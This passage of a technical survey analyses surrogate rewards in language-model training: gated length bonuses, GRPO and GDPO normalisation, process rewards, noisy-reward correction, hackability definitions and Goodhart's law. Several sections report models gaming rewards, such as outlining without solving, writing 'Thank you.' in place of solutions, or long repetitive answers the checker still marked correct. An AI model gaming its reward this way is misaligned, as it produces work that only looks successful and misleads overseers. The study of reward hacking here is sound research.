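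A large enough bonus still gives short answers the higher combined reward. The threshold is 0.10 when the bonus is added and about 0.143 when it is gated. But a gate limits the loss of accuracy. With a gated bonus b, no policy's combined reward can exceed its accuracy times 1 + b, so the policy with the highest combined reward must have at least 1/(1 + b) of the best achievable accuracy. With b = 0.12 and a best accuracy of 80 percent, that minimum is about 71 percent.

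The gate matters most on hard problems. Suppose the model solves a problem 5 percent of the time after long reasoning and never without it. If the bonus is simply added to the task reward, an instant wrong answer gets 0.12, more than the 0.05 that long reasoning gets on average. With a gated bonus, the instant answer gets nothing.

### Normalising rewards within a group

These calculations assume that the learner maximises the combined reward as written, but many algorithms rescale rewards first. A widely used one for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model generates a group of responses, and the algorithm gives each response an advantage:

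(reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. To estimate how well the model usually does, GRPO uses the mean reward of the group, while PPO trains a second network.

Dividing by the standard deviation can erase differences between rewards. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider a group of two responses and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If one response earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are 0 and 1 and the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the second response earns both rewards instead, the totals are 0 and 2, but the standard deviation also doubles, so the advantages do not change. The algorithm therefore reinforces a response that earns both rewards no more strongly than one that earns a single reward.

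Leaving out the division restores the difference, giving advantages of ±0.5 in one case and ±1 in the other. But when Liu and colleagues tried this while training a small model to call software tools, the model got the required output format right 0 percent of the time over five runs, compared with 76 percent with ordinary GRPO.

Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. A response that earns one reward now gets 0.71 when the other response earns none, and a response that earns both gets 1.41. GDPO then rescales these totals across the whole training batch so that they don't grow as designers add rewards. On the tool-calling task, GDPO raised the small model's average accuracy from 30.2 to 32.8 percent and its correct formatting from 76.3 to 80.7 percent. With a model twice the size, accuracy rose by 1.7 points and correct formatting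 by 0.6.

GDPO doesn't recover every difference that summing the rewards loses. In the paper's example, two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second. All three total 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of zero. The paper states that GDPO would give non-zero advantages here. This is true of each reward taken alone, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

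Separate normalisation also corrects for differences in scale. If correctness ranges from 0 to 1 and a surrogate from 0 to 20, the surrogate determines most comparisons even if both have a weight of 1. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Two is better than one*, where they trained a model without any task reward. One surrogate measured how many of the model's sampled answers agreed with each other, from 0 to 1. The other measured how confident the model was in each word, on a scale that depends on the size of its vocabulary. When they added the two before normalising, the confidence signal was roughly ten times as strong as the agreement signal in the updates, and accuracy suffered. Normalising them separately removed the imbalance, but the model still degenerated after about 240 steps unless the researchers added another safeguard.

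The drawback of separate normalisation is that the weights no longer mean what they do in a plain sum. A reward that nearly every response earns has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it magnifies the few exceptions. Suppose 8 of the 16 responses in a group are right, and all 16 are short except one of the right ones. With 1 point for being right and 1 for being short, the long right response and the short wrong ones have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the long right response 0.97 for correctness and −3.75 for length, for a total of −2.78. The short wrong ones get −0.97 and 0.25, for a total of −0.72. Before the final rescaling, GDPO discourages the long right response almost four times as strongly as each wrong one.

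Gating the length reward so that only right answers can earn it corrects this. Of the 16 responses, 7 then earn it, and the long right response totals about 0.11 while the wrong ones total about −1.82. So the choice between adding and gating can matter even more under separate normalisation than in a plain sum.

### Length penalties in practice

Models trained to reason step by step often write thousands of tokens (word fragments) even for easy problems, so rewards for brevity are among the most heavily studied surrogates. In their main mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues gave 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. All the models learned to be brief first. The smallest model reached the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness dropped and recovered only later.

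Adding the length reward left all three tested models less accurate on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, than they were before training. Accuracy fell less with GDPO than with GRPO. A model with 7 billion parameters started at 55.4 percent and ended at 53.1 percent with GDPO and 50.2 percent with GRPO. On the easier tests, accuracy mostly held steady or rose, and GRPO was sometimes slightly more accurate, so the paper's claim that GDPO is consistently better is a little too strong.

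Lowering the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the limit by at most 1.3 points. The share rose clearly only at 0.25. The researchers attribute the small effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward. It also fits the example of A and B, where changing the weight from 1 to 0.5 makes no difference because B is best at both weights.

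The gate, which let only correct answers earn the length reward, worked better than any of these weights. With the gate and GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 57.7 percent on AIME, above its starting accuracy, and exceeded the length limit in 12 percent of answers instead of 86 percent. With the gate and GRPO, it reached 53.3 percent and exceeded the limit in 29 percent. The gate also made the weight a more useful control, since lowering the weight now steadily increased the number of long answers.

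A gate doesn't remove every trade-off between rewards. In a programming experiment, researchers added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, to a pass-rate reward and a gated length reward. On one set of problems, the share of programs with errors fell from 13.2 to 2.5 percent under GDPO, with almost no change in the share of tests passed. On another set, the share of programs with errors fell from 36 to 28 percent, but the share of tests passed also fell, from 48 to 45 percent.

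Much of the same team had earlier studied an even simpler rule. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) gave zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. This reverses the gate, so a correct answer gets its reward only if it is short enough. A wrong answer gets no reward at any length, so the model gains nothing by giving up quickly.

With this rule, the average answer became 69 percent shorter for a 7-billion-parameter model and 77 percent shorter for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Both models became more accurate on all five mathematics tests, although the larger one gained only 0.2 points on AIME. These results also depended on several changes to the training algorithm. At the start of training, all 16 answers to nearly half the prompts earned zero, mostly because they ran over the limit. With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy kept falling. When the researchers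 divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of each group's own, it recovered after about 100 steps. They also skipped prompts whose answers all succeeded or all failed, and allowed larger updates to unlikely words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new line of reasoning.

Other length penalties, tried with the improved algorithm, changed the balance between length and accuracy but did not improve the trade-off. The researchers conclude that the algorithm matters more than the form of the penalty, but this looks too general given their later gating results, where the form of the length reward determined whether the 7-billion-parameter model gained or lost accuracy on AIME. Shortening also lowered the accuracy of a stronger 8-billion-parameter model, which cut its answers by 55 percent but fell from 66.4 to 63.5 percent on AIME. The researchers attribute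 this loss to training problems that were too easy for the model. They recovered the accuracy by adding only part of the trained model's changes to the original model, which undid some of the shortening.

### Why length penalties on wrong answers are risky

The experiments above used a length limit, so two answers within it earned the same length reward. A penalty that grows with every token behaves differently under GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose a group has two wrong answers, one slightly longer than the other, and the penalty is tiny. The difference in reward is tiny, but the standard deviation is proportionally small, so the advantages are ±0.71, the same as if one answer were right and the other wrong. Making the penalty ten times smaller doesn't change them, so a small penalty still trains the model strongly to be brief when every answer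 in the group is wrong.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared length rewards on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Before training, the model solved 88.8 percent of 500 mathematics problems, using 5,553 tokens on average. All eight methods that applied a continuous length signal to wrong answers eventually collapsed, meaning the model's reasoning became very short and its accuracy fell well below its peak. For example, subtracting up to 0.3 points from every answer in proportion to its length left the model with 561 tokens and 68 percent accuracy. Of the six methods that applied length rewards only to correct answers or used a fixed limit, one collapsed.

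They also gave correct answers a bonus for brevity and varied the weight of the length signal on wrong ones. The model collapsed at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. At a weight of zero, where only correct answers received the bonus, one run ended at 84.4 percent with 2,255 tokens and the other at 59.6 percent with 591. Restricting the bonus to correct answers therefore did not prevent collapse, because GRPO still favours shorter correct answers and the model can go on shortening its reasoning until the reasoning no longer works.

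The evidence on wrong answers is weaker than the paper suggests. It reports only one run at each non-zero weight, and one of the two correct-only runs also collapsed, so the three collapses could partly be bad luck. The printed reward formula also subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, but the explanation assumes the opposite. In a group of two wrong answers, the problem is that the advantages stay the same size instead of shrinking as the lengths get closer, whereas the paper argues that they grow without limit.

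To prevent the second kind of collapse, Lee and colleagues adjust the weight of the brevity bonus according to accuracy. The weight starts at 0.02 and grows by 2 percent per step while accuracy holds up. If accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more over the last 100 steps, the weight shrinks by 5 percent per step. They also measure length against the recent average for correct answers, so the standard moves as answers get shorter. With these changes, the model ended at 88.4 percent accuracy and 2,134 tokens, a 62 percent reduction in length. On the hardest problems, accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. Training on correctness alone had already cut length by 26 percent with no loss of overall accuracy, so the surrogate accounts for only part of the reduction.

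### Format and language rewards

Format rewards depend on whether an output has the required structure, such as tags around the reasoning or the right fields in a tool call. A program can check this exactly, but a well-formed answer may still be wrong. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 describes combining a reward for accuracy with one for putting the reasoning between designated tags.

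They also found that the model mixed languages in its reasoning, so they added a language-consistency reward directly to the accuracy reward. The new reward was the proportion of words in the reasoning that belonged to the target language. It slightly lowered the model's performance, but they kept it because people preferred the more readable text. This surrogate did some harm if only correct final answers matter, but it was useful if the designers also want reasoning that a person can follow, which the accuracy reward doesn't measure.

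### Adding up scores for individual steps

A process reward gives a single solution many scores, so the designer also needs a rule for combining them. The standard choice in reinforcement learning is to add them. Suppose each sound step scores 0.9 and each wrong step scores 0.1. A correct solution in three steps totals 2.7, while a solution with nine sound steps and one wrong step totals 8.2, so the learner can score higher with a padded wrong solution than with a short correct one. Taking the minimum instead gives the correct solution 0.9 and the flawed one 0.1, and extra sound steps don't raise the score.

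In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) compared these two rules in training. They trained a process reward model on a large set of solutions in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, then used its scores to train three language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their method, PURE, uses the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get zero. They approximate this by multiplying each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores, so they can leave the rest of the training code unchanged.

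With summation, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, the model's average over five mathematics tests had dropped to about 30 percent, from 39.5 percent before training. Adding a reward for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum, training remained stable for over 200 steps, and the best saved version averaged 49.3 percent. Though trained without reference answers, it slightly outperformed a model trained only on final-answer rewards, which averaged 48.3 percent. On one of the tests, training with process rewards reached the same accuracy as training with final-answer rewards in about 30 percent as many steps.

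Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking. In one, which occurred under summation, the model learned to think about the problem without solving it. The process reward model gave high scores to opening steps that laid out an approach and lower scores to the calculations that followed, where mistakes occur. In one example, summation made the opening steps more likely and the faulty calculations less likely, which pushes the model towards describing a solution without carrying it out. Using the minimum instead made every step in that example less likely, most of all the first wrong one.

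Other runs produced answers consisting of one enormous step. The cause was the baseline, the typical reward that the algorithm subtracts before deciding whether to reinforce a response. These runs subtracted an average step score once for every step, so of two solutions with the same overall score, the one with more steps had more subtracted. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by calculating the baseline per token.

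In the remaining kind, the model stopped doing mathematics and wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for a harmless opening remark can't take into account that no solution follows. This happened around step 270 even with the minimum, and Cheng and colleagues saw it in every experiment that used only process rewards. They attribute it to the design of the reward model, but the minimum also favours short solutions, because adding a step can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged but never raise it.

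To prevent this, they supplied correct final answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems and added 1 point when the model got one of those right. Training was then about as stable as with final-answer rewards on every problem, and the average rose to 53.3 percent. Of the 5-point lead over final-answer rewards alone, 4.5 points come from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, where the score went from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On the other two base models, the mixture led by 3.8 and 2.7 points, and AMC23 contributed much less. These smaller leads are probably a better guide to what the mixture adds.

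Final-answer rewards can also reinforce bad solutions. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards in the mixture, one model began producing long, repetitive answers that the automatic checker still marked as correct. Accuracy collapsed within five updates. They tried giving these answers zero reward, but the model began producing other forms of repetition that their detector missed.

Other researchers have also had mixed results with process rewards. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) finds that process rewards are often better than whole-answer scores for choosing among finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of process rewards is less clear because the model can exploit noise in the step scores.

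Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested surrogate rewards with no noise to exploit. They generated arithmetic word problems with a known structure, so a program could check every step exactly. They trained models with 100 million parameters on problems needing 11 to 14 operations and tested them on problems needing 15 to 20. One reward was a weighted sum of the final-answer score and the proportion of correct steps. Another was a gate that rewarded the final answer only if every step was right.

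Both improved the first-attempt success rate by roughly 4 to 5 percent compared with rewarding the final answer alone. The best weighted sum gave 80 percent of the weight to the steps, and the gate did better than that. However, the test counted a solution as correct only if its steps and its answer were both right, so the process rewards trained the models on part of what the test measured.

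## What makes a surrogate reward misspecified

A language model that grades clinical notes can make random errors, such as passing a note today and failing the same note tomorrow. It can also make systematic errors, like the judge that Dandapanthula and colleagues studied, which gave credit for invented vital signs. Random errors mostly slow learning, and grading each note several times averages them out. Repeated grading doesn't remove systematic errors, which change what the policy learns. A policy trained on grades that reward invented vital signs learns to invent more of them.

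### Correcting random errors

Random errors can bias a reward if they are more common in one direction. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) considers a learner that sees only a reading of the true reward, which is sometimes wrong. Suppose the learner sees 0 in 20 percent of cases where the true reward is 1, and sees 1 in 10 percent of cases where it is 0. The readings then average 0.8 when the true reward is 1 and 0.1 when it is 0.

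This can be enough to favour the wrong policy. Suppose one policy finishes the task in a single step, with a true reward of 1, and another wanders for ten steps, with a true reward of 0 at each. On average, the readings add up to 0.8 for the policy that finishes and 1.0 for the one that wanders.

The remedy is to replace each reading with a number that makes the averages come out right. Let a replace a reading of 1 and b replace a reading of 0. Then a and b must satisfy

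0.8a + 0.2b = 1

0.1a + 0.9b = 0

The solution is a = 9/7, or about 1.286, and b = −1/7, or about −0.143. When the true reward is 1, the corrected reward averages 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. When the true reward is 0, it averages 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. Under the corrected reward, the average total is 1 for the policy that finishes and 0 for the one that wanders.

In general, let e₊ be the chance of reading a true 1 as 0, and e₋ the chance of reading a true 0 as 1. The replacements are

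a = (1 − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

b = −e₋ / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Wang and colleagues call the result a surrogate reward. They prove that Q-learning with this surrogate still converges to the optimal action values under the usual conditions on step sizes. To extend the method to more than two reward levels, the designer lists the probability of each reading for each true reward in a table called a confusion matrix, then inverts the matrix.

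The correction makes individual rewards noisier. In the example, the two possible values are 10/7 apart instead of 1, which roughly doubles both the variance and the paper's upper bound on the number of samples needed. With error rates of 50 and 40 percent, the bound would be 100 times as high as without errors. If the two rates add up to 100 percent, the reading no longer depends on the true reward, and the formulas divide by zero.

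Designers rarely know the error rates, but they can estimate them from repeated readings if each action in each state always has the same true reward. They treat the most common reading for each state and action as the true reward and count how often readings differ from it. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, at one of the heavier noise settings, a learner using raw readings scored 17.2 out of 200. With the correction, it scored 185.8 using known error rates and 189.3 using estimated ones.

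### When errors depend on behaviour

This correction assumes that the error rates are the same for all behaviour. Suppose the grader of clinical notes fails 20 percent of good notes and passes 10 percent of bad ones, as before, but the bad notes it passes are exactly those with invented vital signs. A policy that writes only good notes averages 0.8 before the correction and 1 after it. A policy that always invents vital signs passes every time, so it averages 1 before and 1.286 after. The correction leaves the wrong policy ahead and increases its lead from 0.2 to 0.286.

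Estimating the error rates from repeated readings doesn't help either. The grader passes such a note every time, so the most common reading is wrong but the estimated error rate for those notes is zero. A designer could use a separate correction for each kind of behaviour, but would first have to know which kinds the grader misjudges and how often. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a 2017 impossibility result by Everitt and others, which shows that any learner can be misled without some assumption about how rewards become corrupted.

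Later work by Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, doesn't require known error rates and can handle continuous rewards, such as a robot's speed. They train a network to predict the distribution of readings for each move, and treat the most likely range of readings as the true one. Their methods had the best return, or came within 5 percent of it, in 44 of 48 test settings, compared with 11 for the best earlier method. But Chen and colleagues still assume that the distribution of readings depends only on the true reward. The grader violates this assumption when it passes notes with invented vital signs. Because a pass is the most likely reading for such notes, the network would learn it as the true reward.

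A simple way to write down a systematic error appears in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026):

reward = α × acceptability + (1 − α) × spurious feature

The spurious feature is one that people's recorded preferences happen to favour, such as a confident tone, but that doesn't make an answer acceptable. The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the reward matches acceptability. The reward gives acceptability a weight of α and the spurious feature a weight of 1 − α. With α = 0.6, a hesitant answer with acceptability 0.9 and confidence 0.2 gets 0.62, while a confident answer with acceptability 0.7 and confidence 0.8 gets 0.74. The less acceptable answer ranks higher, and more evaluations of the same two answers would not correct this.

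### Three kinds of mistake in a written reward

In research on misspecification, the "true reward" can stand for either the task reward or the intended objective.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) divides misspecified rewards into three types and illustrates them with traffic control. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right considerations but weights them wrongly. Suppose the true reward is higher for short commutes and for gentle acceleration, because acceleration adds to carbon emissions. A proxy with too small a penalty for acceleration then puts too little weight on reducing emissions.

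In an ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different measure for the same concept. For example, a designer might measure congestion by average speed instead of average commute time. Suppose ten cars travel at 20 metres per second, including one merging from a ramp. If that car stops on the ramp and the other nine speed up to 25, the average speed rises to 22.5, but the car on the ramp never arrives.

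In a misspecification of scope, the proxy covers only some of the places or times that matter. For example, a city might measure traffic speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive. Optimizing for highway speed can then push congestion onto local streets.

The types of misspecification overlap. Pan and colleagues classify a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost as ontological, but it could equally be a misweighting that gives political cost a weight of zero. Misspecification also isn't always harmful. Of the nine misspecified rewards they tested, five lowered the true reward.

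### Leaving out something of value

Under some conditions, a reward that leaves out something of value is certain to do harm eventually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove this from the following premises:

1. People value several attributes of the world, and more of any one attribute is better if the others stay the same.
2. The attributes compete for limited resources. Once those run out, raising one attribute means lowering another.
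3. The proxy rewards only some of the attributes, and more of those always raises it.
4. The system keeps optimising until the proxy is as high as it can go.
5. Any large enough change to the world is either impossible or bad. More precisely, for every level of utility, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set.
6. At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious damage.

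As long as an attribute that the proxy omits is above its minimum, the system can raise the proxy by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. So if the system settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, though that state might still be acceptable.

For any level of utility, however low, the set of possible states with at least that much utility is closed and bounded, so one of them has the highest proxy score in the set. From that state, the system can still raise its proxy score by giving up some of an omitted attribute to gain more of a rewarded one. The resulting state must be outside the set, so its utility is below the chosen level. A system that maximizes the proxy therefore ends up below that level too.

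The paper's example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. If the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, utility is 16. As the system optimises the proxy, it can pass through a state where all four are 5 and utility is 20, the highest possible. The proxy keeps rising until revenue and engagement are each about 7.07 and the other two are zero. Utility is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

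The loss is limited here because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would free no more attention, so the system has no incentive to do it. The theorem's stronger conclusion, that utility can end up arbitrarily low, holds only if the omitted attribute's minimum value is low enough.

The most questionable premise is that large changes always turn out badly. It holds, for example, if further gains in an attribute are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. It fails if each unit of diversity the system gives up always yields a unit of revenue worth twice as much. Optimising revenue then never becomes harmful, even though the proxy ignores diversity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the premise is necessary as well as sufficient. Where it fails, a system can fully optimise some incomplete proxy while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

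They also describe two ways to avoid the loss. If the system holds every omitted attribute constant, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does, but this means protecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most. This works if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the proxy.

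### Hackable pairs of rewards

The size of an error in a reward does not reliably predict how much harm it causes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learner that, after reaching a valuable final goal, must spend a long time elsewhere before it can reach that goal again. Suppose the final goal gives a reward of 100 and each attempt takes 50 steps, so the best policy averages 2 per step. A designer then adds a reward of 5 for each step spent at an intermediate goal that is useful only as a means to the final one. The added reward is a twentieth of the reward for the final goal, but a learner that stays at the intermediate goal forever averages 5 per step and never reaches the final goal.

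It is therefore more useful to ask whether two rewards rank behaviour in the same order. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified whenever it ranks behaviour differently from the true objective. They find sources of this failure in every common way of rewarding language models. A reward model reduces many people's varied preferences to one number, and a language-model judge has its own blind spots. A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

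Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turn the comparison of rankings into a formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two rewards are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. One reward can still rank two policies as equal when the other gives a higher value to one of them.

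Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms. If the proxy also gives nothing for the bedroom, it becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic then earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2.

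If the robot can also act at random, even the proxy that leaves out only the kitchen becomes hackable. A robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, averages 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, its proxy reward rises to 1 and its true reward falls to 1.

The paper's main theorem applies to every environment with finitely many states and actions. It shows that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping satisfies this condition, but a proxy that is just a simplified version of the true reward doesn't.

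The proof is easiest if the learner can choose a policy at random before each episode. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and another that is worst under both. As the probability of choosing the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the expected return under each reward rises linearly from its lowest value to its highest.

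Suppose another policy does as well as the 60 percent mixture under the true reward and as well as the 80 percent mixture under the proxy. The 70 percent mixture then scores higher than this policy under the true reward but lower under the proxy, so the rewards are hackable. They avoid this only if each policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, which makes the two rankings identical.

Most learners choose each action from the current state alone, so they can't make a single random choice at the start and stick to it. For these learners, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that a policy's return depends linearly on how often it takes each action in each state. If a policy gives every action a nonzero probability, small changes to it can shift these frequencies in any direction the environment allows. Unless the proxy return and the task return increase in exactly the same direction,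 some small change raises the proxy return and lowers the task return. This is still true among policies that are almost optimal under the proxy, or almost deterministic, because both sets leave room for such changes.

### Is the definition too strict?

By this standard, almost every proxy in use is hackable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the definition clearly too restrictive in *Correlated Proxies*, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". One problem is that it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. For example, a dishwashing reward can count as hackable because some policy might solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no one expects a robot to discover that policy while learning to wash dishes. The definition also ignores how large the disagreement is and how likely training is to reach it, so hackability shows only that a proxy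 could improve while the true reward falls.

One response is to consider only a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in the set behave differently, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, which is why the cleaning robot's proxy could safely leave out the kitchen.

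This shows that the definition doesn't rule out every useful proxy, but it doesn't help much in practice. A designer's proxy may still be hackable even though the theorem guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists. Language models also sample their words at random, and training can adjust the probabilities by tiny amounts, so their policies don't form a small finite set. For most designers, the more practical question is whether optimising the proxy will leave them worse off than before.

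### Comparing the result with a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers choose a proxy because it works for behaviour they already have in mind. With ordinary human drivers, for example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. A reward is therefore a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. This excludes the true reward multiplied by −1. Optimising that would lower the true reward, but it was never a reasonable proxy.

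Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens with a policy that is optimal under it. In the traffic example, stopping cars on the ramp raises average speed but makes some commutes far longer than with human drivers, so it counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the correlation to derive a guarantee for training that stays close to the reference policy.

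The two definitions can conflict, as in this small example. Suppose a language model can give one of three answers, X, Y or Z. Their true rewards are 0, 10 and 9, and their proxy rewards are 0, 8 and 10. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its average true reward is about 6.3 and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.96.

The proxy is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, because it ranks Z above Y and the true reward ranks Y above Z. It isn't hackable under the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, because the policy that maximises the proxy always answers Z and earns a true reward of 9, which is 1 point below the best possible result but above the reference policy's 6.3.

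In a one-step task like this, the definitions can disagree only in this direction. If optimising a correlated proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy, then the proxy and the true reward rank these two policies in opposite orders.

Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether a proxy is hackable also depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy instead answers Y 90 percent of the time, and X and Z 5 percent each. It earns 9.45 on average, and the correlation is still high, at 0.94. The policy that maximises the proxy still earns 9, which is now less than the reference policy earns, so the same proxy is hackable. A designer who starts from a weak policy could therefore conclude that a proxy is safe, then find that optimising it makes a stronger policy worse.

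A proxy can also correlate highly with the true reward and still lead to a very bad outcome. Suppose the reference policy that gives X, Y and Z equally often can also give a fourth answer, with a true reward of −50 and a proxy reward of 20. If it gives this answer once in a million times, the correlation is still 0.96 to two decimal places. But the policy that maximises the proxy now gives the fourth answer every time, and the proxy is hackable under both definitions.

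## Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern is likely to break down when people try to use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law, and its best-known form comes from Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on auditing British universities: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A surrogate reward is a measure that training turns into a target, so the same surrogate can help under light training and do harm under heavy training.

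### One proxy at increasing pressure

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* includes a small example in which a language model has three possible outputs, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B 49 percent of the time each and C 2 percent of the time. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy score is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times a spurious feature, whose values are 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy scores are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64.

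Under the reference policy, this looks like a good proxy. Its correlation with quality is 0.88, because it correctly scores A well above B. Its only error is to score C above both, and C is rare.

Training multiplies each probability by exp(β × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Only the ratios between these factors matter, so it is easiest to measure the scores relative to A's. At β = 20 the weights are

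A: 0.49

B: 0.49 × exp(20 × (0.48 − 0.62)) = 0.49 × exp(−2.8) ≈ 0.030

C: 0.02 × exp(20 × (0.64 − 0.62)) = 0.02 × exp(0.4) ≈ 0.030

They add up to 0.550, so the probabilities are about 0.892, 0.054 and 0.054. The average quality is 0.892 × 0.9 + 0.054 × 0.6 + 0.054 × 0.4 ≈ 0.86.

At β = 200, the policy almost never gives B. C's weight is 0.02 × exp(4) ≈ 1.09 and A's is 0.49, so the policy gives C 69 percent of the time. The paper gives the average quality at the start and in the limit, and the values in between follow from the formula.

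| β | A | B | C | Average proxy score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 20 | 89% | 5% | 5% | 0.613 | 0.857 |
| 200 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| no limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Quality peaks at about 0.862 near β = 29. Beyond β = 121 or so, it is lower than before training.

Differentiating the formula with respect to β shows why the two averages diverge. As β increases, the average of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy score under the current policy. For the score itself, this is the variance, which is never negative, so the average score can't fall. For quality, the covariance is positive at first because the policy still gives B often, and the proxy correctly scores A above B. Once B is nearly gone, the policy chooses mostly between A and C, which the proxy ranks in the wrong order,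 so the covariance turns negative and average quality falls.

### Four mechanisms

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection to a goal. They call these regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial, and note that the four often occur together.

In the regressional case, selecting for a high score also selects for error. Suppose a reward model gives each response the score M = V + N, where V is the quality and N is an error. The error belongs to the response, so grading it again doesn't help. Let V and N be independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_N², and define

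k = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_N²)

The covariance of V with M is σ_V², and so is the covariance of kM with M. The difference V − kM therefore has zero covariance with M. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the average of V − kM is zero whatever the score. It follows that

E[V | M = m] = k · m

If quality has variance 4 and the error has variance 1, then k = 0.8, and a response that scores 5 has an expected quality of 4 and an expected error of 1.

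Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(βM), which is exp(βV) times exp(βN). Multiplying a normal density by such a factor shifts its mean by β times its variance, so the average quality becomes 4β, the average error β and the average score 5β. The average score therefore exceeds the average quality by 1 point at β = 1 and by 3 points at β = 3. Both this gap and the average quality grow without limit as β increases, so this mechanism alone never makes further training harmful.

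Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional error unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats it as the easiest of the four to deal with, because Bayes' rule gives the correction, which here is to multiply each score by k. The correction can change which response ranks highest if some scores are noisier than others, but not if every score has the same error variance. For example, if a grader with an error variance of 4 gives a response a score of 6, then k = 0.5 and the response's expected quality is 3. That is lower than the expected quality of a response that the more accurate grader scores 5.

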